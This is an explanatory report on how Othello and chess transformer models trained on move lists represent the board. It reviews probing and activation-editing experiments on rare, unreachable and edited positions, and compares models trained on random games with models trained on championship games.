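# Othello and Chess Sequence Models on Synthetic, Unreachable and Perturbed Board Positions

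## The games, the models and the kinds of unusual position

Othello and chess sequence models are small neural networks that learn a board game from written lists of moves, without seeing a board or being told the rules. Each is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and is trained to predict the next move from the moves so far. After training on enough games, it picks legal moves nearly every time, and researchers can recover the position of the pieces from the numbers inside it. Testing a model on ordinary games does not establish how much of the game it has learned, because those games usually resemble the ones in training. Since 2022 researchers have therefore tried these models on positions that ordinary games do not contain: boards that arise from random moves, boards that no legal game can produce, and boards that exist only as an edit to the model's internal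 state.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues introduced chess as a test of whether a language model keeps track of a changing situation in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They chose chess because researchers can know the exact state of the game after every move, which they can't do for the situations described in ordinary prose. They trained a transformer on 200,000 games, then gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of games it had not seen, plus the square of one piece, and had it predict where that piece would move. The predicted destination was legal 97.7% of the time when the piece was the one the player actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time when it was another piece that could have moved. They explain the drop by noting that the other piece has legal moves but often no sensible ones, and the model had trained only on sensible play. So even the earliest experiment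 showed performance falling when the input differed slightly from the training games. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a successor with ten million games, trains models to output the whole game state after every move. The experiments most relevant here still train models to predict moves, so researchers have to find out what the models know about the board.

### Othello and chess

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour occupy the four centre squares at the start, and black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc that outflanks one or more opposing discs, meaning that they lie in an unbroken straight row (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player must then flip every outflanked disc in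 all directions. A player must move if able to outflank a disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. Discs never leave the board or change squares. The game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 moves, since 60 squares are free at the start.

One move can recolour discs at the far end of the board, so the colour of a square depends on many moves besides the one that filled it. Each new disc must also touch an opposing one, so the occupied squares always form a connected group around the centre. A position with a disc in a corner and empty squares all round it is therefore unreachable, meaning that no sequence of legal moves produces it. Anyone who knows the rules can still list the legal moves on such a board.

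A chess model has more kinds of things to track than an Othello model. Each square is either empty or holds a pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen or king of either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Pieces move between squares, and captures remove them from the board. The contents of the 64 squares do not fully determine the legal moves, because castling and en passant (a special pawn capture) also depend on earlier moves.

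Chess moves can be written in more than one format. The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format gives the start and end squares, so f1b5 moves whatever stands on f1 to b5. Game records in the PGN format, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", usually give only the piece and its destination, so the reader has to know the position to work out which knight can get to f3. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a chess model on PGN text one character at a time.

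Playing strength is measured by Elo rating, which is computed from past results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score roughly 76%. Stockfish, the usual opponent in these experiments, is a conventional chess engine that explicitly represents the board and the rules. At full strength it plays far better than any human, but Karvonen puts Stockfish level 0 at around 1300 Elo, well within reach of an amateur.

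### From move list to prediction

A sequence model treats each move, or each character, as a token, which is an arbitrary entry in a vocabulary. The Othello model that most later work examines, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), uses 60 tokens, one for each playable square. The tokens don't indicate that C4 is next to B4, so the model has to learn the board's geometry from the games.

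It turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through eight layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the result. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

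x_mid = x + Σ Att(x), then x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The sum runs over the attention heads. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values, like all intermediate values the model computes, are called activations. Activations change with every game, while the weights stay fixed after training. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector for the latest move into a probability for each possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next move and adjusts the weights. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the standard Othello model has 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

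Those games determine what counts as a good prediction. When players choose at random, every legal move is equally likely, so a model does best by spreading its probability evenly over the legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that the standard model learns to do this. With human games, a model does better by predicting what a person would play, so a chess model is not wrong to give a legal but silly move almost no probability. This is one reason to score such a model by its legal-move rate, the share of its predicted moves that are legal, rather than by whether it finds every legal move.

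A conventional program would track an Othello game by updating a board after each move, up to 60 times in a row. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that it has to compute the board after every move in parallel, in a fixed number of steps. It must therefore use a different method, which could fail on positions that the conventional program would handle correctly. This is a reason to test the model on unusual positions.

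### Reading the board with a probe

To test whether a model tracks the board, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state of each square from the model's activations. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx). For each Othello square, it computes three weighted sums of the 512 activations and converts them into three probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer so that it can compute combinations that a weighted sum can't. Its formula is softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

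Li and colleagues used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below 20% error. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network with random weights, so the model had evidently learned something about the board during training. Its representation of the board seemed nonlinear only because of how the squares were labelled. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled them as mine, yours and empty, where "mine" is the colour of the player whose turn it is, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

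The difference arises because the model predicts moves for both sides, so the useful fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player on move. Let m be +1 for that player's disc and −1 for an opposing one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is the product m·t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, though a hidden layer can compute it. For a linear probe, the direction that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next, so the two cancel out over a whole game.

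Such a probe can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that got all of those right and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 76%. The linear colour probe of Nanda and colleagues reaches at most 75%, about what one would expect if it could not distinguish black discs from white ones.

The episode also shows how a powerful probe can mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the worry that the original nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself, rather than reading it from the model. Nanda gives the extreme case, in which a strong enough network used as a probe could extract the list of moves and work out the board from scratch. A linear probe is far less able to do this, so the mine/yours result is stronger evidence that the model represents the board than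 its modest gain in accuracy suggests.

### Changing the board with an intervention

Even a perfect linear probe establishes only a correlation. The board might sit in the activations as a by-product that no later layer uses. An intervention tests for this. Take a game with board B and choose a board B′ that differs from it in one square. Alter the activations in mid-run until the probe outputs B′, let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the predicted moves are legal on B′ or on B. With a linear probe the alteration is a single addition:

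x′ = x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for the wanted state (for example, "mine" on E6) and α sets the strength of the push. The move list doesn't change. Later layers still use the unedited earlier moves and can undo a single edit, so researchers often repeat the edit in several successive layers.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a crow that calls out Othello moves to explain the logic of perturbing a position. Someone changes the position while the crow is away, and when the crow returns, it calls a move that is legal only in the new position. It is hard to see how the crow could do that without using the position.

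A successful edit does not prove that the model always works this way. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe got the whole board right, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a crude shortcut may be enough. But edits to the board still changed the predictions in these endgames, and they guess that the model runs more than one mechanism in parallel.

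### Board update and move read-out

The unusual positions are meant to test whether a model works out the board and applies the rules or relies on regularities of its training games. A model that applies the rules should play legally anywhere, since the rules are the same on every board, but one that relies on those regularities should fail as positions move away from the training games.

*MetaOthello* (2026), a study of families of Othello-like games, defines a game as a triple of a starting board B₀, a validation rule V that takes a board to its legal moves, and an update rule U that takes a move and a board to the next board. After k moves the board is Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁), and the legal moves are V(Bₖ). This report uses *board update* for how a model gets from the moves to the board, and *move read-out* for how it gets from the board to the legal moves. These names are not standard, but findings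 about the network's layers support the distinction. Singh and colleagues describe layers 0 to 4 of the Othello model as building the board, and layers 5 and 6 as containing neurons that respond to patterns that make a move legal. Short decision trees over the true board accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

Rules and regularities are not always distinct, though. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on work from summer 2024, found that the Othello model uses many small local rules. Under one of them, roughly, if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error.

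On the read-out side, the report counts 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. In the later layers, it found neurons that matched 75.2% of these patterns very closely and 90.6% on a looser criterion. A model that checked all 1,036 patterns on a correct board would play legally on every board, including unreachable ones, because the patterns together are the rule of legality written out square by square. Local rules can therefore generalise as widely as a compact algorithm, so legal play alone does not show which of the two a model uses. Board update looks like the weaker step, since a rule of thumb such as the one about A4 holds after most move sequences but not all.

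A model's predictions can also stay legal when its internal board is wrong, as when it has the wrong colour on a square that no legal move depends on. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes that more recent work finds the Othello model's internal board especially fragile among boards that share the same legal moves.

### Four kinds of test position

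| Position | What the model works from | Step under test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal but rare | A valid move list of an unfamiliar sort, such as a random opening or an opening absent from training | Board update and move read-out together |
| Legal but forced | A valid move list in which a detour or an adversary overrides the model's preferences | Both together, often where they are weakest |
| Unreachable | A board that no legal move list leads to | Move read-out |
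| Edited inside the model | An ordinary move list, with the board changed in the activations | Move read-out, and whether it uses the decoded board |

Which positions are rare depends on the training games. Twenty random moves take a chess model trained on human play far from its training positions, whereas random moves are normal for the Othello model trained on random games. To create rare positions for that model, Li and colleagues withheld from training every game that began with one of the four possible first moves. An illegal move after a rare opening could come from an error in updating the board or in reading out a move from it. Researchers need a probe to tell which, because an error in the decoded board points to the update, while an illegal move despite a correct decoded board points to the read-out.

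A detour replaces the model's chosen move with another legal one and lets the game continue. An adversary searches for the valid sequence most likely to produce an illegal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversaries to test chess models for soundness, meaning that the model's chosen move is legal after every valid sequence. A single counterexample is enough to disprove soundness, which no average over sampled positions can establish. Some of the paper's algorithms also use the error of a linear board probe, which makes them directly relevant to board update.

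Unreachable and edited positions overlap. A model that only reads moves from the normal start cannot receive an unreachable board as input, so researchers have to write one into its activations. But many edited boards are reachable, since flipping one disc may produce a position from some other game. Li and colleagues separately tested edits that produce reachable boards and edits that produce unreachable ones, with 1,000 cases of each. Both kinds of edit bypass the model's own updating of the board, so a success doesn't show whether the model would have reached the right board from a list of moves. A failure is harder to interpret, because an imprecise edit can also disturb other squares.

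## Othello models trained on random games and on championship games

Li and colleagues trained the same network design on two sets of Othello games, one of random legal moves and one of games between tournament players. The model trained on random games made far fewer illegal moves, and its internal representation of the board was much more accurate. The two sets differ in size as well as style of play, so either difference, or both, could explain these results.

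### The two datasets and the error rates

For the championship dataset, Li and colleagues combined 7,605 games from one online source with 132,921 from another. They randomly split these roughly 140,000 games 8:2, which left about 112,000 for training. The synthetic dataset has 20 million games for training and 3.8 million for validation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that 95.0% of the championship games and 99.1% of the synthetic ones run to the full 60 moves.

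It is somewhat unclear how the random games were generated. Li and colleagues say they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, where a leaf is a finished game. Taken literally, this would favour moves that leave more ways to finish the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, describe the generator as choosing each move with equal probability from the legal ones. The ideal prediction is exactly uniform over the legal moves only under the second procedure.

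Both models have the same eight-layer design and start from random weights. Li and colleagues tested them on games not seen in training, checking at every step whether the move with the highest predicted probability was legal. This top-1 prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. At these rates, the championship model would make about three illegal top-1 predictions in a 60-move game, while the synthetic model would make one in fewer than 1% of games.

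The championship model's 5.17% error rate is less impressive given that a much smaller model did about as well. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained models on random games. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time, though the comparison is rough because it was tested on random games. Editing the board representation inside one-layer models had little effect on their predicted moves, so a model can play legally about 95% of the time without relying on the board that a probe finds in it.

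The top-1 measure is also lenient, because it only checks whether the model's most likely move is legal. *From States to Dynamics* adds up all the probability that the synthetic model gives to illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. If the model sampled its moves from these probabilities, it would play illegal moves much more often than the 0.01% figure suggests, especially near the end of the game.

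### Withholding a quarter of the game tree

A model could in principle score well by memorising games. Random games soon diverge, so a full validation game is very unlikely to appear in the training data, but its first few moves will. To remove that overlap, Li and colleagues built a skewed dataset. Black has four possible first moves, which they label C5, D6, E3 and F4. They removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new model on 20 million games from the rest of the tree. Its error rate was 0.02%.

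The paper doesn't say whether the 0.02% error rate covers only games that open with C5 or the whole validation set. The difference is small, because if C5 games were a quarter of the test and contained every error, their error rate would still be only 0.08%. No training game opens with C5, so the model cannot be looking up the move list, or the start of it, among memorised games.

The test doesn't establish that the model can handle boards unlike those in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board. Swapping black's two moves in C5, C6, D6 gives D6, C6, C5, which produces an identical position, and only the first opening is missing from the skewed dataset. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some test boards may occur in the remaining games. They say they aimed to prevent memorisation of the input, which consists only of moves.

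Symmetry weakens the test further. The starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal, and these operations turn C5 into F4, E3 and D6. Every game that opens with C5 is therefore a rotated or reflected copy of a game that opens with one of the other moves. These symmetries aren't built into the network, so it can't simply reflect a game it has seen. But the patterns of discs that make a move legal still occur all over the board in the remaining 20 million games. A model that had learned a separate local rule for each part of the board could pass this test as easily as one that had learned a general rule.

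The skewed dataset removes one of the four opening moves and leaves play after the other three as varied as before. Championship games instead lack, at almost every turn, the legal moves that a strong player would not consider. Li and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for that kind of gap.

### The board inside each model

Li and colleagues trained probes on every layer of both models, using the black, white and empty labels. The nonlinear probes misclassified these percentages of squares:

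| Layer | Synthetic model | Championship model | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 12.4 | 26.4 |

After one layer, the probe recovers the board almost equally well from the two trained models. Its accuracy then keeps improving until layer 7 for the synthetic model, but for the championship model it peaks at layer 4 and then slowly declines. At each model's best layer, the probe gets about one of the 64 squares wrong for the synthetic model and about six for the championship model. Li and colleagues repeated the probe training 100 times with different random seeds, and the results varied by no more than about 0.1 percentage points, so chance in training the probes can't explain the gap. They did not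 retrain the models themselves.

The results most naturally suggest that the championship model is worse at updating the board. On this reading, it gets part of the way to the correct board in the early layers and then stops, while the synthetic model continues to correct its errors. The championship model may also store some of the board in a form that this probe can't detect. This is plausible because linear probes with these labels badly underestimated the synthetic model's board. Their lowest error was 20.4% for the synthetic model and 23.6% for the championship model. Nanda and colleagues corrected this underestimate by using mine/yours labels, but only for the synthetic model.

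With six of the 64 squares wrong, a program that lists all the legal moves would give a wrong list in many positions. The errors matter less for a model that needs only one legal move, since a move is legal as long as it outflanks discs in a single direction. This is probably how the championship model can represent the board so inaccurately and still choose a legal move almost 95% of the time. If so, its legal-move rate on ordinary games overstates how accurately it represents the position.

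### Which squares affect a move

To see which parts of the board each model uses, Li and colleagues drew what they call latent saliency maps. A saliency map colours each part of an input by how much it affects the output. Here the input is a list of moves, so they made the map from the board inside the model instead. They take the model's preferred move and record its probability, p₀. They then use an intervention to change one square s of the model's internal board, and record the new probability of the same move, pₛ. The saliency of the square is

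Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ

A large positive value means the move became much less likely when that square changed. They repeat this for every square and subtract the average over the board before colouring the map.

In the synthetic model's saliency maps, the squares that make a move legal almost always score higher than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced Othello player could guess from the maps what the model had learned. Even an ideal model would give the other squares some saliency. If ten moves are legal, each should get a probability of 10%, and an edit on the far side of the board that makes an eleventh move legal should lower each to about 9%.

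The maps also miss squares that matter. Suppose a move outflanks two discs in a row, with the player's own disc at the far end. Changing the nearer disc to the player's colour makes the move illegal, because the disc being played no longer has an opposing disc next to it in that direction. Changing the farther one leaves the move legal, since that disc now closes off a shorter row, so only the nearer disc shows up on the map. When a move outflanks discs in two directions, changing a square in one of them may have no effect, because the other is enough to keep the move legal.

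On the championship model's maps, the squares that determine whether a move is legal usually score high, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert moves depend on the whole board. This is plausible, because a change elsewhere can turn a good move into a bad one. But inaccurate edits could produce the same pattern. The edits rely on a probe, and the championship model's best probe gets nearly one square in ten wrong, so an edit meant for one square may alter several. The published maps show a handful of positions and don't distinguish between these explanations.

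Hazineh and colleagues drew a similar map for a model trained on random games, and included moves that were illegal before the edit. A move's score rose after edits that would make it legal and fell after edits that would make it illegal. This is a stricter check than looking only at the preferred move, but they did not apply it to a model trained on championship games.

### Quantity, coverage and strategy

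The synthetic model had about 178 times as many training games, and this alone might account for the gap. Karvonen writes that attempts to find and edit an internal board in the model trained on human Othello games gave poor results, and he suspected that the small dataset was the cause. So he trained chess models on 16 million human games, about 120 times the size of the human Othello set, and the larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Human games can evidently be enough for a model to learn to make legal moves, at least in chess and on ordinary positions. But his games came from Lichess, a public website open to players of all levels, and they probably contain far more bad moves than championship games do, so his result doesn't isolate the effect of quantity either.

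Bad moves matter because they affect how much of the game tree the training games cover. Strong players avoid most legal moves, and a championship dataset ten times the size would mostly add games of the same kind. The best evidence that coverage makes a difference comes from outside board games. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The three training sets were 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and 91 million random walks. One measure was the share of continuations possible from one location but not another that the model correctly identified as such. The score was 20% for the shortest routes, 24% for the altered ones, and 100% for the random walks. The random-walk dataset was also about three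 times larger than the next largest, but its size is unlikely to explain the jump, since ten times as much data and a larger model had raised the score by only four points.

Training on championship games also puts less pressure on a model to learn exactly which moves are legal. If a position has ten legal moves and experts only ever play two of them, equally often, the best prediction gives each of those two a probability of 50% and everything else zero. Nothing in training then distinguishes the eight legal moves that nobody plays from the illegal ones. By contrast, a model trained on random games has to tell every legal move from every illegal one to predict well. But this difference doesn't explain why a championship model's first choice is so often illegal, since experts play only legal moves. If anything, the top-1 test should be easier when only one or two moves are likely.

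Li and colleagues can't separate these explanations because their championship model was trained on fewer, narrower games with a different target, and they apparently tested each model only on its own kind of game. To separate the explanations, one could train a model on 112,000 random games, or on 20 million games between strong programs, and test every model on both kinds of position. For chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* comes closer to this design, with 500,000 games of each kind.

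### Seven language models on the same games

Yuan and Søgaard made part of the missing comparison by varying the amount of data. They trained seven general-purpose language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5), ranging from small models to ones with seven billion parameters, on both of Li and colleagues' datasets. They tried each model with and without pretraining on ordinary text, and set aside 20,000 games from each dataset for validation and testing. The table gives the lowest and highest top-1 error rates among the seven models without pretraining, each tested on the kind of game it was trained on.

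| Training games | Championship error (%) | Synthetic error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8 | 35.6–73.6 |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7 | 23.7–37.8 |
| All championship games (about 113,000) | 3.6–5.7 | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6–21.2 |
| 2 million | – | 7.7–16.3 |
| All synthetic games (about 23.8 million) | – | below 0.1 |

With the full datasets, models make fewer errors after training on random games, which matches the original gap. With 20,000 games, all seven models instead make fewer errors after training on championship games. All seven also do better with the full championship set than with 2 million random games. GPT-2, for example, has an error rate of 5.6% with the championship set and 10.4% with the random games. Random games therefore don't reduce the amount of data needed to learn legal play, and the synthetic model's near-perfect score depends on having a very large number of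 them.

Quantity therefore explains much of the headline figures of 0.01% and 5.17%. It does not follow that championship games teach the rules more efficiently, because the championship test stays close to what the model has seen. Strong players repeat popular openings and choose among a few sensible moves. Random games soon reach positions that were not in the training data, even when the model has trained on 2 million games. Yuan and Søgaard did not test the championship models on random games, where they would probably do worse. The detour tests that Vafa and colleagues ran on the two original models support this expectation.

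The size comparison also has weaknesses. Yuan and Søgaard trained with default settings, so models given larger datasets probably also trained for more steps, which may explain some of the improvement. More data didn't always reduce errors, either. BART makes more errors with 2 million synthetic games than with 200,000. Pretraining on text often increased errors, as with GPT-2, whose error rate on the full championship set rose from 5.6% to 13.6%.

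They also tested the models on producing two consecutive moves. Error rates rose to between 21.9% and 28.1% for models trained on the full championship set, and to between 2.8% and 5.5% for those trained on the full synthetic set. These rates are much higher than the sum of the one-move error rates. If a synthetic model is wrong less than 0.1% of the time on one move, two predictions in a row should fail less than 0.2% of the time. Something about the two-move task must be harder than predicting the next move from a list of real ones, but the results don't identify what.

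Yuan and Søgaard put more weight on comparing the models' internal representations. They gave two models the same games and looked for a linear map W from one model's last-layer activations to the other's, minimising ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. In one version they told the procedure which activations came from the same position. In the other they didn't, and a second network guided the search by trying to tell the two sets apart. The score is the average cosine similarity after mapping, which is 100% when the vectors point in the same direction. They report up to 99% accuracy and consider this much stronger evidence than probes that the models learn the board, but the highest score in their table of model pairs is 97.2%, for BART and Mistral trained on synthetic games.

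Similarity between two models is weak evidence that either represents the board, because the method never compares them with the true position. Both models receive the same moves, so they could match because both record which squares the players have used, without representing the colour of any disc. BART and Mistral also reach 97.2% when the procedure has to find the matching positions itself but only 79.1% when it is given them, which is odd because the extra information should help.

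Yuan and Søgaard also examined a few positions in which the model's representation of the predicted move was most similar to that of a neighbouring square. This suggests that the models learn some of the board's geometry, which they need to apply the rules on any board. None of these tests used an unfamiliar board, so they don't show whether the models apply the rules correctly on one. Even on ordinary random games, models with high similarity can still play poorly. The models in the similarity table were trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many synthetic games, BART's first choice was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%.

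## Editing an Othello model's board into unreachable positions

Li and colleagues tested an Othello model on unreachable boards by editing its activations. They gave the model an ordinary game, changed one disc in its internal representation of the board partway through the computation, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the changed board. Their error figures come from the model trained on random games, not the one trained on championship games.

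### The gradient edit

Suppose a game has run for 20 moves and the aim is to make the model treat a white disc on E6 as black. Li and colleagues edit only the vector for the latest move, because the next-move prediction comes from there. They run the model up to a chosen layer, feed this vector to their nonlinear probe, and compute a loss L, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to "black" on E6. Then they change the vector in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

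x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the target board and α is the step size. This is gradient descent, as in training, except that it changes the activations and keeps the weights fixed. After several steps, the probe classifies E6 as holding a black disc. The model then computes its next layer from the edited vector, and the same procedure edits that layer's output, and so on through the last layer.

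Researchers repeat the edit because later layers can undo it. In one published case, they flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but a probe on the next layer showed the old colour again. After a few more edits, the old colour did not return.

Edits worked best when they started at layer 4. An edit that starts much earlier alters vectors that don't yet reliably represent the board. One that starts near the end changes the board that the probe reads, but too few layers remain to compute new moves, so the model still predicts moves for the old board.

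This update does not protect the other 63 squares. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty, weighted by β, for changing them, but it did not clearly help. The average error was 0.22 without the penalty, 0.77 at β = 0.2 and 0.19 at β = 0.3. They describe the method as robust to the choice of optimiser, step size and number of steps, but this variation suggests that small differences in error don't mean much.

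### A worked example

In this example, black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black plays F4, which outflanks the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White's only disc is now on D5, and white can play D3, F3 or F5, because each is in line with D5 with one black disc in between. The edit then changes E5 from black to white inside the model. In the diagram, B and W are discs and + marks a legal move for white.

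```
      Before the edit           After the edit
     C   D   E   F   G         C   D   E   F   G
3    .   +   .   +   .         +   +   +   +   +
4    .   B   B   B   .         .   B   B   B   .
5    .   W   B   +   .         .   W   W   .   .
```

White's disc on E5 makes three new moves legal: C3 (over D4), E3 (over E4) and G3 (over F4). D3 and F3 remain legal because of the disc on D5. F5 becomes illegal because the disc it would have outflanked is now white. The legal moves are therefore C3, D3, E3, F3 and G3.

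No game can reach the edited board, which has three black discs and two white. A game has five discs on the board only after the first move, which always adds a black disc and turns one white disc black, leaving four black and one white. A model that had memorised the replies to F4 would still predict D3, F3 and F5 after the edit.

The error measure compares the model's N most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, where N is the number of legal moves, here five. The error is the number of illegal moves in the model's list (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from it (false negatives). If the edited model's top five are C3, D3, E3, F3 and F5, then F5 is a false positive and G3 is a false negative, so the error is 2. The error is always even because each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one.

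### Natural and unnatural cases

Li and colleagues built two benchmarks of 1,000 cases each. Each case consists of a partial game, a square and the state to write into that square. The edited board can also arise in some other legal game in the natural set, but not in the unnatural set. The paper doesn't explain how they generated the unnatural cases or established that the boards were unreachable. After one move, counting the discs is enough to show that a board is unreachable, but in the middle of a game one would have to rule out every possible order of moves.

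| Average error per case | Natural | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| With the edit | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The first row scores the model's original predictions against the legal moves on the edited board. Its values are low because flipping one disc changes only about two legal moves on average. The edit therefore has to correct a few moves without disturbing the rest, and it nearly always does. Errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.06 means that at most 3% of the unnatural cases contain any mistake.

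Another version of the paper starts the edit at layer 5 and counts a move as predicted if its probability exceeds 1/(2N). There, the edit reduces the errors from 2.23 and 1.76 to 0.22 and 0.18, a drop of about 90% in both sets. Unreachable boards cause no visible extra difficulty in either version, though it would be wrong to conclude that they are easier.

Li and colleagues included the unnatural cases to answer the objection that a probe might translate stored information about the move sequence into a board that the model itself never uses. If so, the model should make more errors on unreachable boards, because no sequence of moves leads to them. The low error on these cases suggests that the activations describe a board and not just a sequence.

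An accidental control makes this more convincing. Li and colleagues also tried the edit with their linear probes, which used the labels black, white and empty, and the results were worse than with no edit at all. So pushing the activations towards the intended probe output isn't enough unless the probe matches the way the model stores the board.

### Editing with a single direction

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same trained model with their mine/yours probe. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the latest move's vector at every layer, without using gradient descent. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which Li and colleagues had not tried.

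| Average error per case | No edit | Gradient edit | Added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They don't give separate figures for natural and unnatural boards, but nearly all the erased boards are unnatural. In a game without passes, the number of discs determines whose turn it is. Erasing a disc lowers the count by one without changing the turn, and a legal game could only reach that combination if a player had passed.

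Erasing a disc also contradicts the move list more directly than flipping one does. Nanda and colleagues found that the model computes which squares are empty almost immediately, because the attention heads in the first layer pass on where players have moved. After that step, a probe can tell empty from occupied squares 98.9% of the time. The earlier moves' vectors therefore still contain the information about the erased disc, but adding the "empty" direction overrides it in almost every case.

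On positions after move 30, where the model may be using a shortcut, their edits still cut the error from 1.99 to 0.11.

These error counts depend only on the ranking of the moves, though, so a newly legal move could get a much lower probability than the others and still make the top N. Baldwin points out in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that this happened in Nanda's first experiments with linear edits. Li and colleagues partly address this for the gradient edit by also measuring how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the legal moves, and they report the same trend.

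### Where the edits fail

Hazineh and colleagues edited only one layer at a time, in their own models trained on random games. At a given point in a game, they picked two possible moves, played the second, and then changed the activations so that the probe decoded the board the first would have produced. If the edit worked, the model's output should resemble its output after the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the probe decodes the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

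The boards in this experiment are all reachable, so its failures can't be due to unreachable positions. More likely, the model has already turned the board into a set of moves by the last two layers, and the board that remains in the activations no longer affects its output. A probe's accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't indicate whether later layers will use the information it decodes.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that late in a game the model relies on surface statistics, meaning regularities in the move lists that don't depend on the board. Nanda and colleagues' endgame result is evidence against a strong version of this claim. The two experiments used different measures and edited different numbers of layers, so the model may just be better at repairing a single edit late in the game.

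Baldwin trained a model of the same design on 5 million random games and tried larger changes. One edit in layer 4 flipped two discs of opposite colours at once. The model then gave almost no probability to moves that were illegal on the new board and spread its probability evenly over the legal ones. Baldwin also edited a single layer to place discs on empty squares, with near-perfect results. This never happens in a training game, where every occupied square is either in the move list or one of the four in the centre.

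Other edits changed more than Baldwin intended. In one position, flipping the corner disc on A1 from white to black should have had no effect on the legal moves. But the probe's directions for A1 and the neighbouring square B2 partly overlap, so the edit flipped B2 as well. The model then gave B4 a low probability, which was wrong for the intended board but right for the one the edit had produced. Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap comes from the model or from the probe, which may have learned to use B2 as a clue to A1. In either case the overlaps add up, and Baldwin considers it infeasible to flip ten or more discs this way.

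To change the whole board, Baldwin ran the linear probe in reverse. Baldwin used the pseudo-inverse of the probe's weight matrix (the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none) to compute activations that would produce the probe scores for a chosen board. These replaced the model's activations after one layer, which discarded everything in the original activations that the probe doesn't capture.

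The method worked best after layers 4 and 5, across about 28,000 replacements with boards taken from other random games. The probabilities weren't perfect, but in the example Baldwin shows, the model still clearly separates legal from illegal moves. When the board was replaced after earlier layers, it mostly reverted to the real game's board. After later layers, the activations lacked intermediate results that the model needs to work out the moves.

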